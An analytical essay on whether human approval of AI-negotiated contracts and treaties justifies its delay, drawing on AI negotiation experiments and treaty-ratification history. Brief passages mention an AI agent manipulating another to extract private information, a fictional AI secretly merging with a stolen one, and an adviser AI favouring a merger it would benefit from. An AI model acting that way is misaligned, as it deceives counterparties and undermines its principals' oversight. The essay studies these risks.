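Some exchanges have tried a simpler reform called a speed bump, which briefly delays incoming orders. If it delays every order equally, the fastest firm is still first when the delay ends. A speed bump changes the result only if something else can happen during the delay, such as a dealer cancelling an outdated price. In 2015 the Canadian exchange TSX Alpha began delaying most orders by one to three thousandths of a second, while letting certain orders from dealers through without delay.

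Researchers disagree about how Alpha's delay affected trading. *The Value of a Millisecond* (Chen, Foley and colleagues, 2017) found that it helped dealers on Alpha but made trading conditions worse across the Canadian market. *Speed Segmentation on Exchanges* (Anderson, Andrews and colleagues, 2018) found no evidence that it affected trading costs across the market. Alpha changed its fees at the same time, which makes the delay's effect harder to isolate.

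An equal 30-day waiting period in a treaty works more like a batch auction than a speed bump, as long as both governments announce their decisions on the same day. If each could announce as soon as its own 30 days had passed, the government that started its review first could still finish first.

### From trading shares to settling with a rival

Meals, batteries and shares are standard goods, and a buyer who misses one can usually find another. A settlement between two powers is a single deal on terms written for them, and signing first gains little when nobody else can conclude it. A government therefore can't use the size of the advantage in Magentic Marketplace or London to estimate how much it would lose by taking a month over a treaty, though some settlements are more like a market than others.

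| Feature | Shares | A treaty between two powers | What would make the treaty more like a race |
|---|---|---|---|
| Other buyers | Several fast firms | None | A third power can take the same deal |
| How the deal closes | The first valid order wins | Both powers must consent | One side will accept whoever signs first |
| Terms | Standard, apart from the price | Written for these two powers | The offer is public and anyone can accept it unchanged |
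| Chance to try again | Within a minute | Perhaps never | The powers make many small agreements |

Suppose a small country owns the only deep harbour on a disputed strait. It publishes fixed terms for a 50-year lease and promises the harbour to the first power that signs. Two rivals want it, and neither needs the other's consent. A power whose AI can sign tonight will beat one whose parliament needs a month to ratify, much as the fastest trading firm gets an underpriced share.

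The small country created this race by the rule it chose, and it could just as easily ask for sealed bids due in three months. Both parliaments would then have time to approve a bid, and the small country might get a better price. Similarly, a customer can tell its agent to wait for a second proposal, and a stock exchange can process orders in batches. Whoever controls how a deal closes can often remove most of the reward for speed, and may profit from doing so.

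Of the settlements between powers considered so far, mergers most resemble a race. In the earlier example with four equally strong powers, each merger removed two possible partners from the market, and no exchange or other body could make everyone wait for the same date.

The powers would also run this race only once. A trading firm that loses a race can try again a minute later, and after a few thousand attempts it knows how much money it loses by being slow. A government has no such record to help it decide how long its parliament may take, and if it is left out of the merger, it may not get another chance.

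## Whether human approval improves the deal

Waiting for approval makes sense only if reviewers can tell good terms from bad ones. In the earlier calculation for a company's contracts, approval was worth almost nothing when reviewers caught only one bad contract in ten. The most relevant experiments show what people do with an AI's proposals and what kinds of mistakes AI negotiators make, though they don't directly measure how often reviewers catch bad contracts.

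### Overruling the AI move by move

*Choose Your Agent* compared an adviser, a coach and a delegate in a trading game that 243 people played in groups of three. Each player held chips of several colours and privately knew what each colour was worth to them, so a swap could leave both sides better off. On each turn one player proposed a swap, such as seven red chips for three green ones, and the other two privately accepted or declined. If both accepted, one was picked at random to make the trade. A game lasted nine turns, and players earned a bonus based on how much value they had added to their chips.

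Every group played three games, one with each kind of help, all provided by Gemini 2.5 Flash. Players could change or ignore the adviser's recommendations, but they couldn't veto the delegate's moves. They could choose not to use the AI on any turn, and nobody could see whether the others were using it.

The researchers scored each group by the share of the largest possible gain it achieved. In an earlier experiment, groups without AI averaged 0.537.

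| Help available | Change in the group's score | *p*-value | *p*-value after correction | Players who preferred it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adviser | +0.006 | 0.888 | 1.00 | 44% |
| Coach | +0.026 | 0.506 | 1.00 | 15% |
| Delegate | +0.084 | 0.033 | 0.10 | 19% |

The remaining 21 per cent of players wanted no AI at all. One who preferred the adviser liked that "I still have full control".

A *p*-value is the probability of seeing a difference at least as large as the one observed if the help had no effect. Making three comparisons gives three chances of a fluke, and correcting for this raises the delegate's *p*-value from 0.033 to 0.10, above the usual threshold of 0.05. The delegate's benefit is therefore plausible but not established. The groups without AI also played at a different time, when other conditions may have differed.

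The AI's skill may not explain the whole gain either. When the researchers simulated games with AIs in all three seats, the average score was 0.595. Groups with access to the delegate scored about 0.62, although people still made roughly half the proposals. The gap is small enough to be due to chance, but if human involvement were the only thing holding the AIs back, they should have scored higher alone.

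### How much the human filter explains

The researchers blame a "human filter", in which people weaken the AI's good proposals before the other players see them. Players changed the offers they asked for from the adviser 29 per cent of the time, and made the trade smaller more often than larger. People tend to favour cautious, even swaps, such as one chip for one chip. With the coach, only 30.5 per cent changed their offer after hearing its comments. When deciding whether to accept someone else's offer, they kept their original decision 96 per cent of the time.

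But the filter explains less of the difference than this suggests. The accepted trades show where the value came from.

| Accepted trades | Adviser games | Delegate games |
|---|---|---|
| Offers made with AI | 158 trades, average joint gain 3.20 | 160 trades, average joint gain 3.29 |
| Offers made without AI | 157 trades, average joint gain 2.68 | 186 trades, average joint gain 3.11 |

Offers from the AI adviser, which a person could edit or discard, were worth only about 3 per cent less than offers from the AI delegate, which went straight to the other players. Nearly nine-tenths of the difference between the two kinds of game came from offers that people made without AI, based on multiplying the averages by the number of trades. Players used the adviser more often than the delegate, for 55 per cent of their offers compared with 49 per cent.

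The researchers think that the delegate's good offers encouraged everyone to trade better. Players who never used the delegate to make an offer did 21.6 per cent better than players in the earlier groups without AI. But accepted AI offers were almost as good and as numerous in the adviser games, which showed no such benefit. The researchers acknowledge that skilled bargainers may simply have chosen to play by hand because they couldn't control the delegate.

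Time pressure probably mattered too, because the AI took about 10 of the 60 seconds players had for each turn. A committee with a month to read a contract is under much less pressure, but it also has more time to make good terms worse.

People's caution could be useful outside the game. An even swap may help build trust between companies that will deal with each other for years, but players in a nine-turn game had little time to benefit from that trust. They also thought they were dealing with people, and might have treated the same offers differently if they had known an AI was making them.

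The experiment mainly shows how people treat good proposals, because the AI bargained better than people on average, so it can't tell us how often they would stop a disastrous one. To test that, the researchers would have needed to mix in some harmful proposals and count how many the players rejected. They would also have needed to ask for a decision only after the AI had finished bargaining, which is closer to ratification than approving each move. The researchers suggest a veto window but didn't test one.

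### Recognising a poor deal

Participants in Anthropic's *Project Deal* couldn't approve or reject the deals their agents made, so the experiment doesn't show whether approval would have helped. But they did judge the deals afterwards, which is part of what a reviewer does. They seemed not to notice that the weak model got worse prices.

One seller's agent sold a broken folding bicycle to the same buyer for $65 when it ran on a stronger model and $38 when it ran on a weaker one. An owner who would have been happy with $30 has no obvious reason to reject $38 unless they know that a better agent could have got $65. Human approval is therefore good at stopping deals that are worse than no deal, but much less good at improving acceptable deals that could have been better.

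After the trading, Anthropic showed participants their results from all four parallel markets and asked them to rank the bundles of things they had bought and sold. Of the 28 people who had the strong model in one mixed market and the weak model in the other, 17 preferred the strong model's bundle and 11 the weak model's, a split that could easily be chance. This doesn't necessarily mean that they missed something, since saving a few dollars on a lamp may matter less to them than getting the lamp they wanted.

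In September 2026 Anthropic published a second experiment, *Project Swap*, that looked more closely at what people want. Employees in six offices each brought in a book to give away, talked to Claude for about five minutes about what they liked to read, and then sent an agent to trade with the other participants' agents. Each participant also ranked ten books, so the researchers could compare that ranking with the agent's.

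The agent put 61 per cent of pairs in the same order as the person it represented. Ten books make 45 pairs, so it got about 27 right. Guessing would get half of them right. Anthropic concluded that the market fell short mostly because the agents knew too little about their participants, not because they traded badly.

Using a stronger model helped the agents trade but couldn't make up for this lack of information. According to the French technology site Clubic, 201 employees took part, and an agent running on the strong model scored 0.12 points more than one on the weak model. Telling the agent to be ruthless added only 0.02. Both figures use Claude's ranking of the books, so they measure how well an agent pursued what it thought its person wanted. An agent could score well by getting a book that person would never read.

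Human approval is most obviously useful when an agent misjudges what its user wants, because someone offered the wrong book can often see the mistake in seconds. The man whose agent bought him a snowboard he already owned would presumably have said no. A longer conversation beforehand might also prevent such mistakes without delaying the deal, but people don't always think of what the agent needs to know. Few people asked about their hobbies would add that they don't want a duplicate of their snowboard.

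Governments could have the same problem. A minister may tell an AI negotiator how many warships the navy needs and forget to mention a small island where fishermen from both countries shelter in storms. She might notice the omission as soon as she saw the island on the wrong side of a line in the finished treaty.

### Contracts that lose money

Liang and Xu (2026), in *When LLM Agents Negotiate*, looked for a more basic mistake. Nine models bargained in pairs over supply contracts, in 9,840 negotiations. The seller could make a product for 30 a unit, and the buyer could resell it for 60. The two had up to ten rounds to agree on the number of units and the total payment. Only the buyer knew whether it could expect to sell about 80 units or about 40. Each AI had the formulas for its profit and instructions to reject any contract that would lose it money.

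| Models | Contracts accepted at a loss to one side | Share of possible gains achieved, ignoring delay | Average rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weakest (GPT-4o-mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Qwen2.5-14B) | 19.2% | 91.0% | 2.75 |
| Middle (GPT-5-mini, Gemini 3 Flash, Qwen3-32B) | 0.6% | 96.4% | 2.93 |
| Strongest (GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro, Qwen3-Max) | 0.0% | 98.9% | 3.25 |

A seller that agrees to supply 80 units for 2,200 has accepted a loss, because making them costs 2,400. A reviewer who checked the arithmetic would catch this, but a few lines of code would too, without delay. A buyer's losses are slightly harder to find. One that expects to sell 40 units but orders 60 for 2,600 will bring in only about 2,400. Its software can catch the mistake if somebody has entered the sales forecast.

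Liang and Xu left out human approval and automatic checks to see how the models behaved without them. They recommend automatic profit checks for the weaker models. Human reviewers like those in the earlier example, who caught 60 per cent of bad contracts and wrongly rejected 2 per cent of good ones, would also help a company using the weakest models. But the reviewers would do slightly more harm than good if the company used the middle group of models and the values of good and bad contracts stayed the same.

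The strongest models' record doesn't show that they can sign every kind of contract without review, because they had all the relevant formulas and each contract consisted of just two numbers. A real supply contract might look profitable but ruin the company through a clause that makes it liable if the product catches fire. Such contracts may still need human reviewers, but the reviewers will have fewer simple losses to find.

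Profit checks also miss an unequal division of the gains. When models bargained against copies of themselves, the buyer received on average 40 per cent of the gains with OpenAI's models, 50 per cent with Google's and 70 per cent with Alibaba's Qwen models. When Alibaba's strongest model sold to the strongest models from the other two companies, it kept only 27 per cent. On a contract with a total gain of 1,000, the seller's reviewer would see a profit of 270 and might be pleased with it. The reviewer would probably learn more from a simulation in which another company's model bargained over the same contract and made 500.

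### Delay during and after the bargaining

The stronger models took longer to agree, and all of them took more than the average of 1.25 rounds that theory predicts for perfectly rational bargainers. Liang and Xu told each AI how much of a deal's value to treat as lost with each extra round. At a loss of 10 per cent a round, a deal reached in round three keeps 81 per cent of its value. Measured this way, delay destroyed between 21 and 34 per cent of the possible gains.

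These losses depend on an instruction, since a round between AIs takes seconds, but they would become real if a person had to approve every offer. If each approval took a day, three rounds would take three days, while approving only the final terms would take one. This is a good reason to let an AI finish bargaining before anyone reviews the result.

A company can also choose how patient to tell its AI to be, however much delay actually hurts it. Among the factors Liang and Xu varied in their experiments, the patience settings accounted for about 90 per cent of the differences in how the two sides shared the gains. A company whose committee takes a month may therefore give away more in the bargaining than it saves if it tells its AI to hurry to make up the time. But the settings were visible to both AIs in the experiments, and a patient setting, like a price limit, may do little good if a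 real rival can't see it.

### What a finished contract leaves out

People who review an AI's agreements may not see the good ones it failed to reach. Walsh's *The surprising power of warmth in AI negotiations* describes a competition, run by researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, in which failures to reach agreement mattered a lot. Participants from more than 40 countries wrote instructions for AI agents, which then held more than 180,000 negotiations over a chair, a tenancy and a job.

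Many participants thought a ruthless agent would do best, but friendly agents generally did better. *Advancing AI Negotiations* (Vaccaro, Caoson and colleagues, 2025) found, in an earlier analysis of about 120,000 negotiations, that the friendly agents' advantage came from reaching more deals. In the deals they reached, they tended to get less for themselves than colder agents did.

A reviewer who reads only finished contracts could choose the wrong agent. Suppose a friendly agent reaches a deal in 90 of 100 negotiations and gains 50 from each deal, while a tough agent reaches one in 60 of 100 and gains 65 from each. The tough agent's contracts all look better, but the friendly agent earns 4,500 in total and the tough one 3,900. The reviewer would need to look at the failed negotiations to see this.

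A person reviewing a finished contract may also see no sign that one AI manipulated the other. According to Walsh, one of the agents that claimed the most value tried to get its opponents to reveal private information, using a trick that wouldn't work the same way on people. The manipulated agent's owner might notice only a slightly disappointing price. All the agents in the earlier analysis ran on GPT-4o-mini, an old, small model, so current models may be harder to fool. But a company that wants to catch manipulation should keep a record of the whole conversation and have a person or a program read it.

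| Mistake | Can a reviewer see it in the finished terms? | Another way to catch it |
|---|---|---|
| The contract loses money | Usually, with the right figures | Software that calculates the profit |
| The principal doesn't want what the AI agreed to | Often at a glance | A longer conversation beforehand |
| A better negotiator would have got more | Rarely | A second AI that bargains over the same deal |
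| The other side manipulated the AI | Rarely | A check of the full conversation |
| The AI failed to reach a good agreement | No | A review of failed negotiations |

### When approval becomes a formality

A reviewer can have the right to reject an agreement and never use it. In *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (1997), the economists Philippe Aghion and Jean Tirole distinguished formal authority, the right to make a decision, from real authority, effective control over it. A boss who knows little about a project has formal authority over it, but she will usually approve what a well-informed subordinate recommends, which gives him real authority.

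In their model, the boss learns what the possible projects are worth with probability *E*, and the subordinate does so with probability *e*. The boss's favourite project is worth *B* to her. The subordinate's favourite is worth a smaller amount to her on average, *aB*, where *a* shows how closely their interests agree. If only the subordinate knows the projects, the boss approves his favourite. Leaving aside the cost of learning about the projects, she can expect

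*EB* + (1 − *E*)*eaB*

if she keeps the final say, and

*eaB* + (1 − *e*)*EB*

if she gives it to the subordinate. The difference, which is what the final say is worth to her, is

*Ee*(1 − *a*)*B*.

The subordinate could instead be an AI negotiator that always knows what the possible contracts are worth (*e* = 1). If the best contract is worth 100 to the company and the AI's choice is worth 80, a reviewer who understands 30 per cent of the contracts adds 6 per contract on average (0.3 × 0.2 × 100), and one who understands 5 per cent adds 1. A signature from a reviewer who understands none of them adds no value but takes just as long to get.

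This assumes that the AI's choice is usually good enough for a reviewer to approve without understanding it. If some contracts could be ruinous, a cautious reviewer might reject every contract she didn't understand. Her review would then affect which contracts were signed, but the company would lose many good ones.

Aghion and Tirole also argued that subordinates who expect to be overruled put less effort into finding good projects, which gives bosses a reason to interfere less. This reason is weaker for AI negotiators, which don't need the hope of getting their way to keep working. The people who set them up might still take less care if they expected a committee to overrule them.

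Their paper identifies overload and urgency among the things that give subordinates more real authority, and AI negotiators can easily produce both. Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues (2026), in *How employment is changing at Anthropic*, found that even the company's non-technical employees would need half their working week to read everything their AI agents produced. By August, interactive agents were working six hours for every hour worked by employees. Employees have responded by building tools to track what their agents are doing.

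If reading all the agents' output takes 20 hours, half of a 40-hour week, someone who can spare four hours can read a fifth of it. If the agents produce twice as much, the same four hours cover a tenth. In the contract example, this would halve what the reviewer adds, from 4 per contract to 2, unless she could pick out the contracts that most needed review.

Wilmers and colleagues studied a company that makes AI and uses an unusual amount of it, and most of what an employee's agents produce isn't a contract. A month gives a parliament enough time to read one treaty. If it approves the treaty as a formality, the more likely reason is that the terms are hard to understand or that ministers say the offer expires on Friday.

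Reviewers can also trust an AI too much even when they have the evidence in front of them, a tendency psychologists call automation bias. In *Automation Bias in Mammography*, Dratsch and colleagues (2023) asked 27 radiologists to assess breast scans using suggestions that supposedly came from an AI. The least experienced radiologists assessed about 80 per cent of the scans correctly when the suggestion was right, but only about 20 per cent when it was wrong. The most experienced were misled less often, but their accuracy still fell from about 82 per cent to about 46 per cent.

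The players in *Choose Your Agent* made the opposite mistake and often ignored an AI that bargained better than they did. The researchers hadn't told them how good it was, and players who trusted AI more beforehand used it more. Reviewers could therefore reject too many good contracts while an AI is unfamiliar, then approve too many bad ones once they are used to it. Bad contracts may be even easier to miss when the AI makes few mistakes, because a reviewer who has just read 500 good ones has little reason to expect a problem in the next. Users of Anthropic's coding product similarly sometimes stopped paying attention to approval requests.

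A company can test whether this has happened by slipping some deliberately bad contracts in among the real ones, making sure that nobody can sign them, and counting how many its reviewers reject. If they catch three out of 20, their catch rate is about 15 per cent, although such a small test could easily be off by 10 points or more. With a rate that low, the company would probably be better off improving its review, or scrapping it, than continuing to wait for it.

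### Why the reviewer needs an independent adviser

Reviewers could use a second AI to check the first one's work. It could read every contract overnight, recalculate the profit and search the record of the bargaining for leaked secrets. It could also negotiate the same deal several times in a simulation, much as Anthropic ran its market four times, to see whether the price was good. For a value merger, it could work out what the combined objective would lead to. For example, it could tell a minister before she signed that weights of 60 and 40 would produce no thumbtacks, which she might otherwise miss.

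Such help could shorten a review from a month to a few days, so fewer offers would lapse. Politicians would still need time to argue about what they want.

However, an adviser that makes the same mistakes as the negotiator won't find them. Suppose a negotiator makes a serious mistake in 5 per cent of its contracts. If an independent adviser misses one in ten of these mistakes, 0.5 per cent of contracts will still contain one. But if the adviser is a copy of the negotiator and shares half its blind spots, it will miss the corresponding half of the mistakes and a tenth of the rest, or 55 per cent in total. Mistakes will then remain in 2.75 per cent of contracts, more than five times as many.

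Using another company's model as the adviser should help. Liang and Xu's results suggest that different companies' models have different bargaining habits, although they may still share some faults if they were trained on much of the same text. The adviser also needs the original contract and its own sources of information. If it sees only the negotiator's summary, it can check whether the summary makes sense but not whether it is true.

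Messages that manipulated the negotiator might also fool an adviser that reads them. To guard against this, one AI can judge the contract without seeing the conversation, while another checks the conversation for signs of manipulation. If they disagree, a person can investigate.

The adviser's maker should also have no stake in the deal. A company that earns a fee for each completed contract has a reason to sell an adviser that rarely objects. The risk is greater in a merger between powerful AIs, because an adviser that expected to benefit from the merger might recommend it for that reason. In the fictional scenario where a Chinese company's AI secretly combined with a stolen American one, asking either AI for a second opinion would have been useless.

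A good adviser can also help people decide what to read. In the earlier example, a company's AI finished 1,000 agreements a day and its staff could read 50. If the adviser picks out 40 doubtful ones, the staff can read all of those and ten others chosen at random. The random ones can reveal mistakes that the adviser keeps missing.

But if staff always follow the adviser's recommendation, real authority has moved from one AI to another. The company may still be safer than it was with one AI, as long as the two make different mistakes. Neither AI, however, can know wishes of the principal that nobody has told it. If the adviser in the book exchange had only had the same five-minute conversation to go on, it would probably have had similar trouble choosing a book, and the quickest remedy would have been to ask the reader.

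## How states have handled the wait for ratification

For centuries, governments have sent out negotiators and then decided at home whether to accept the result. The history of their treaties shows what rivals do while one of them is still deciding, although the negotiators were people and the terms were rarely as permanent as a merger.

### What a signature commits a state to

Most of the rules come from the *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties* (Foreign and Commonwealth Office, 1980). Negotiators finished the treaty in 1969, but it did not take effect until January 1980, after enough states had ratified it. The United States has signed but never ratified it, though American officials accept many of its rules as established law.

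Under Article 7 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, an envoy can normally bind a state only by producing full powers, a document authorizing that act. Presidents, prime ministers and foreign ministers don't need the document. An ambassador can settle the wording of a treaty with the host government without it, but needs it to sign a treaty that binds the state on signature. Under Article 14, a signature isn't enough if the treaty requires ratification, if the negotiating states agreed to require it, or if the envoy signed subject to ratification.

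| What the state does | When it has obligations | How it can still get out |
|---|---|---|
| Signs a treaty that binds on signature | As soon as the treaty takes effect | Only as the treaty or general law allows |
| Signs *ad referendum* (provisionally) | From the original date, if it later confirms the signature | By not confirming |
| Signs subject to ratification | Full obligations after ratification; until then it must not defeat the treaty's purpose | By making clear that it won't join |
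| Applies the treaty provisionally | At once, for the parts it applies | By giving notice that it won't join, unless the parties agreed otherwise |

One state may insist on ratification while another is ready to be bound by its signature. The International Law Commission's *Draft Articles on the Law of Treaties*, with a 1966 commentary by the United Nations lawyers who prepared the Convention, calls this "not uncommon". The two powers in the disputed strait are in this position, which diplomats have long treated as ordinary.

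Some governments wanted a state that confirmed a provisional signature to be able to choose a later starting date. The Commission declined to make this a general right because it worried that a slow party could then choose its date after seeing what had happened in the meantime.

Under the standstill in Article 18 of the Convention, a state that has signed a treaty subject to ratification must not do anything that would defeat the treaty's object and purpose, unless it has made clear that it won't join. A power that has promised to hand over a harbour can't blow it up during the review, but it could perhaps sail three more warships into the strait, since it could withdraw them on the day the treaty took effect. Powers that want to freeze ship movements during the review therefore have to agree to that explicitly.

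An AI without authority to conclude a treaty can't conclude a standstill agreement either. Article 18 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties helps with this problem. States that accept the Convention have already accepted a duty not to defeat a treaty's purpose between signing and ratification, so no parliament has to approve that duty for each negotiation. Under Article 24, a treaty's rules about how and when it takes effect apply as soon as the negotiators adopt the text. Two AIs could therefore set a ratification deadline that applied before anyone had ratified.

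The Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties was written for human envoys. Full powers, the document authorizing someone to represent a state in making a treaty, must name a "person", so on a plain reading an AI can't hold them. But Article 11 lets states consent to a treaty by any means they agree on, so two governments could probably agree beforehand that their AIs' signatures would bind them.

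Governments that let AIs conclude agreements without ratification would have to be careful about secret limits. Under Article 47 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, a government is still bound if its envoy ignores a limit on his authority, unless it told the other side about the limit before he gave the state's consent. If the same rule applied to AIs, a government that secretly told its AI to accept no fewer than 30 warships, and found that it had accepted 25, would be stuck with 25. To protect itself legally, the government would have to reveal the limit to its rival beforehand. With ratification, it could keep the limit secret and refuse to ratify a treaty that broke it.

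According to the Commission, the American minister to Romania signed two conventions in 1908 without proper authority. He had no permission to sign one, and he had obtained full powers for the other by leading his government to think he would sign a different treaty. In 1951 a delegate signed a convention on the names of cheeses for both Norway and Sweden, although only Norway had authorised him. The governments could have refused these agreements, which were all subject to ratification, but they ratified them.

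Until the nineteenth century, a sovereign who ratified a treaty was only confirming that the envoy had been properly authorised, and had to ratify if the envoy's papers were in order. Governments later came to use ratification mainly to give parliaments some control over treaties. As dealings between states grew, especially in economic and technical fields, states made more agreements that became binding on signature alone. In 1966 the International Law Commission wrote that states were concluding a very large proportion of treaties without ratifying them.

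This is some evidence that a growing number of agreements leads parties to drop human approval. But states dropped it mostly for routine business and kept it for more formal treaties, as a company does when it sends only its largest contracts to the board.

### Louisiana: signing first and asking later

In 1803 the American envoys Robert Livingston and James Monroe had permission to pay France up to $10 million for the port of New Orleans and the Floridas. France offered them all of Louisiana instead. They bought it for $15 million, which doubled the size of the United States (DocsTeach, *Louisiana Purchase Treaty*).

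American envoys signed the Louisiana Purchase treaty in Paris on 30 April 1803 without waiting months for a reply from Washington, but their signatures did not bind the United States. *Treaty Between the United States of America and the French Republic* (govinfo) gave both governments six months to exchange ratifications, and France would hand over its military posts only after both had ratified. On 17 October, Jefferson told senators in *Message to the Senate Transmitting the Louisiana Purchase Treaty* that France had already ratified and that its diplomat in Washington had the document and was ready to exchange it before the 30th. The Senate approved the treaty three days later, ten days before the deadline.

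Software that enforced a strict mandate, with a limit of $10 million and a list of permitted territory, would have refused to sign this deal. Putnam's voters similarly lost an agreement they would have approved, because they gave their negotiator instructions that were too narrow. Ratification made it safe for the envoys to go beyond their instructions, because their government could still reject the deal. An AI with the same arrangement could bring back an unexpected offer without losing it or committing anybody to it.

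President Thomas Jefferson thought that the Louisiana Purchase went beyond the Constitution, and he drafted an amendment to authorise it. vLex's *Louisiana Purchase Treaty (1803)* describes how he gave way after congressmen objected that Louisiana might be lost because of such scruples. The six-month deadline left enough time for a vote but apparently not for the amendment he preferred.

### Ghent: fighting during the wait

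On 24 December 1814, British and American negotiators in Ghent, Belgium, signed a treaty to end the War of 1812. Fifteen days later their armies fought the Battle of New Orleans. The Naval History and Heritage Command's *The Battle of New Orleans* gives roughly 2,000 British and 250 American casualties, while the American Battlefield Trust's *The Battle of New Orleans* gives 2,034 and 62.

The War of 1812 was still going on when the Battle of New Orleans was fought, though people often describe the battle as coming after the peace. Under Article 1, in the text published with the National Archives' *Treaty of Ghent (1814)*, fighting would stop only when both sides had ratified. The British had wanted this condition. According to the National Park Service's *The Treaty of Ghent*, they feared that the Americans would ask for changes, and kept attacking so that they could continue any further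 talks from a strong position. The British official who carried the treaty and Britain's ratification across the Atlantic had instructions to stop the fighting only if the United States accepted the text unaltered.

Britain therefore agreed to wait for the slower side to ratify, but refused to stop fighting in the meantime. It accepted a limit on what it could gain, since each side had to return nearly all the territory it took after the signing. Ships captured off most of the North American coast more than twelve days after ratification also had to be returned to their owners. In the most distant seas, where news would arrive last, the period was 120 days. These clauses removed much of the reward for fighting on, but could not undo the deaths it caused.

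The dates don't support blaming the battle on ratification. Britain ratified the treaty within days, as Klein recounts on the History Channel's website. The treaty then spent most of the next seven weeks at sea. It reached Washington on 14 February, and the Senate approved it unanimously on the 16th, so human approval in Washington took two of the 54 days. Even if the signatures alone had ended the war, nobody could have told the armies at New Orleans in time.

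### Envoys and the telegraph

Slow communication also gave envoys power that nobody had granted them. In the early 1860s, a letter from Japan to Britain and the reply took more than four months. *The Impact of the Telegraph on Anglo-Japanese Diplomacy during the Nineteenth Century* (Nicholls, 2009) describes how the British envoy, Rutherford Alcock, began by promoting himself to the higher rank his American counterpart held, because the Japanese cared about protocol. The foreign secretary, Lord Russell, confirmed the promotion afterwards.

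In 1864 Alcock organised an international fleet to destroy the guns of a Japanese clan that had closed the Shimonoseki Straits to trade. When Russell heard of the plan, he ordered Alcock home and then wrote again to warn against military action. Alcock did not know of Russell's objections when the fleet attacked in September. After receiving Alcock's full account in November, Russell decided that Alcock had been right.

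Alcock had no permission to start a battle, but in practice he had full authority. Distance only partly excuses him, because the straits had been closed for more than a year, long enough for British officials in Japan to exchange letters with London at least twice. An agent who can't easily consult his government may get used to acting without asking, even when there is time to ask.

From 1870 the telegraph could carry a message between London and Japan in hours. *Under the Wire*, Steury's 2004 review of David Nickles's book of the same name, describes how ambassadors lost much of their freedom as foreign ministries took control. Governments also lost weeks in which tempers could cool. According to TheArticle's *How telegraphy reshaped international politics*, a senior Foreign Office official complained that the telegraph tempted people "to answer off-hand points which had much better be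 considered".

Historians disagree about how much the telegraph changed diplomacy. Nickles thinks it devastated the independence of envoys, but the historian Daniel Headrick argues that expense, garbled messages and stubborn officials preserved much of that independence in distant places. One coded telegram to France in 1866 cost the American government $19,540.50, three times the secretary of state's annual salary. Nicholls finds that London's relationship with its envoy in Japan changed little until the end of the century, when Japan began to matter more to Britain. Steury adds that hurry doesn't explain the First World War very well, because Austria-Hungary took more than three weeks to send Serbia its ultimatum.

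The telegraph moved authority back to governments because envoys could ask for instructions faster, while bargaining still went at the speed of conversation. AI speeds up the bargaining but not the cabinet's decisions. A minister whose AI can finish twenty negotiations in a morning is in a position closer to Russell's in 1864 than to that of his successors who had the telegraph. But the AI can stop and wait for her without facing an emergency like a hostile clan closing the straits, unless the offer is about to lapse.

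### SALT II: keeping to a treaty that nobody ratified

In June 1979 the American and Soviet leaders, Jimmy Carter and Leonid Brezhnev, signed SALT II. The treaty would have limited each country to 2,400 long-range nuclear missile launchers and bombers, and later to 2,250. In December Soviet troops invaded Afghanistan. Carter asked the Senate to postpone its vote, and it never held one.

Both governments nevertheless kept to most of the limits for years, each on the understanding that the other would too. They accused each other of cheating, and in November 1986 the United States openly exceeded a limit, though the treaty would already have expired at the end of 1985.

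The United States and the Soviet Union could observe the unratified SALT II treaty partly because satellites let each side count the other's missile silos, so a large breach would have been hard to hide. The treaty was also easy to keep because it mostly required the two countries not to build more. To reach its lower limit, the Soviet Union would have had to scrap some 250 of the roughly 2,500 launchers and bombers it had when it signed, and it never did. Mutual restraint preserved something close to a standstill, but the cuts depended on ratification.

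SALT II is also an example of a treaty damaged by waiting. Six months passed between its signing and the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan, and the Senate might have approved it if it had voted that autumn. It might also have rejected it, since the treaty had powerful opponents there well before the invasion. Some Americans would have thought the delay was justified, because earlier approval would have bound the United States to a rival that was about to invade its neighbour.

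### Starting before approval

States that want a treaty's benefits during the wait can use provisional application, which means carrying out all or part of the treaty before ratification. Article 25 of the Vienna Convention allows this if the treaty provides for it or the negotiating states agree.

The best-known case, which predates the Convention, is the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT), which 23 countries completed in 1947 to cut taxes on imports. Eight of them, including the United States and Britain, began applying it provisionally on 1 January 1948. To make this safe, they applied many of its rules only as far as their existing laws allowed, and any country could withdraw at 60 days' notice. The American negotiators also had a limited mandate, because Congress had already authorised the president to cut tariffs by up to half.

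Governments expected GATT to become part of a new International Trade Organization, but the US Congress never approved the new organization. Countries went on applying GATT provisionally for 47 years, until the World Trade Organization replaced it in 1995, and got much of the benefit of a ratified treaty. This worked in large part because a country that regrets cutting a tariff can raise it again.

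Russia had a much worse experience with the Energy Charter Treaty, which protects foreign investors in energy. It signed in 1994 and never ratified, but Article 45 required signatories to apply the treaty provisionally, as far as their constitutions, laws and regulations permitted. In the 2000s Russia broke up the oil company Yukos with enormous tax claims and forced sales. The company's main shareholders took Russia to arbitration, and in 2014 a tribunal in The Hague ordered it to pay them about $50 billion.

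Russia argued that its law barred it from applying the treaty's arbitration rules before parliament had ratified them. The arbitrators rejected this argument, but a Dutch court accepted it in 2016 and set aside their awards. An appeal court restored the awards in 2020. Judges had read the same safety clause in opposite ways, and the parliament, which had never approved the treaty, had no say in the outcome.

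In 2009 Russia gave notice that it wouldn't join the Energy Charter Treaty, which it had been applying provisionally, but the treaty still required it to protect investments made during that period for another 20 years. Countries that applied GATT provisionally could leave on 60 days' notice and had few obligations afterwards. An AI that negotiates provisional application should therefore settle what obligations a country will still have after it leaves, and parliament should set a limit on them before the talks start.

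### Offers that left no record

Delay looks survivable in these cases partly because all five agreements got as far as a finished text. If a government decided not to open talks because its rival's parliament was too slow, or quietly accepted a faster partner's offer instead, there may be no treaty for a historian to find. Archives could therefore overrepresent partners who were willing to wait.

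Some losses from waiting for ratification are on record. In 1867 the United States agreed to buy two of the Danish West Indies, St Thomas and St John, for $7.5 million. Denmark ratified the treaty, but the American Senate let it lapse in 1870. A second treaty failed in 1902, when Denmark's upper house split evenly. The United States bought the two islands and St Croix in 1917 for $25 million.

The wait was expensive, though it isn't clear how much slow procedure contributed to it. The lapse was partly a rejection, because senators had reasons to dislike the first deal, including their hostility to the administration that had made it. No faster buyer took the islands, which were still for sale almost 50 years later at a price that wartime fears had pushed up.

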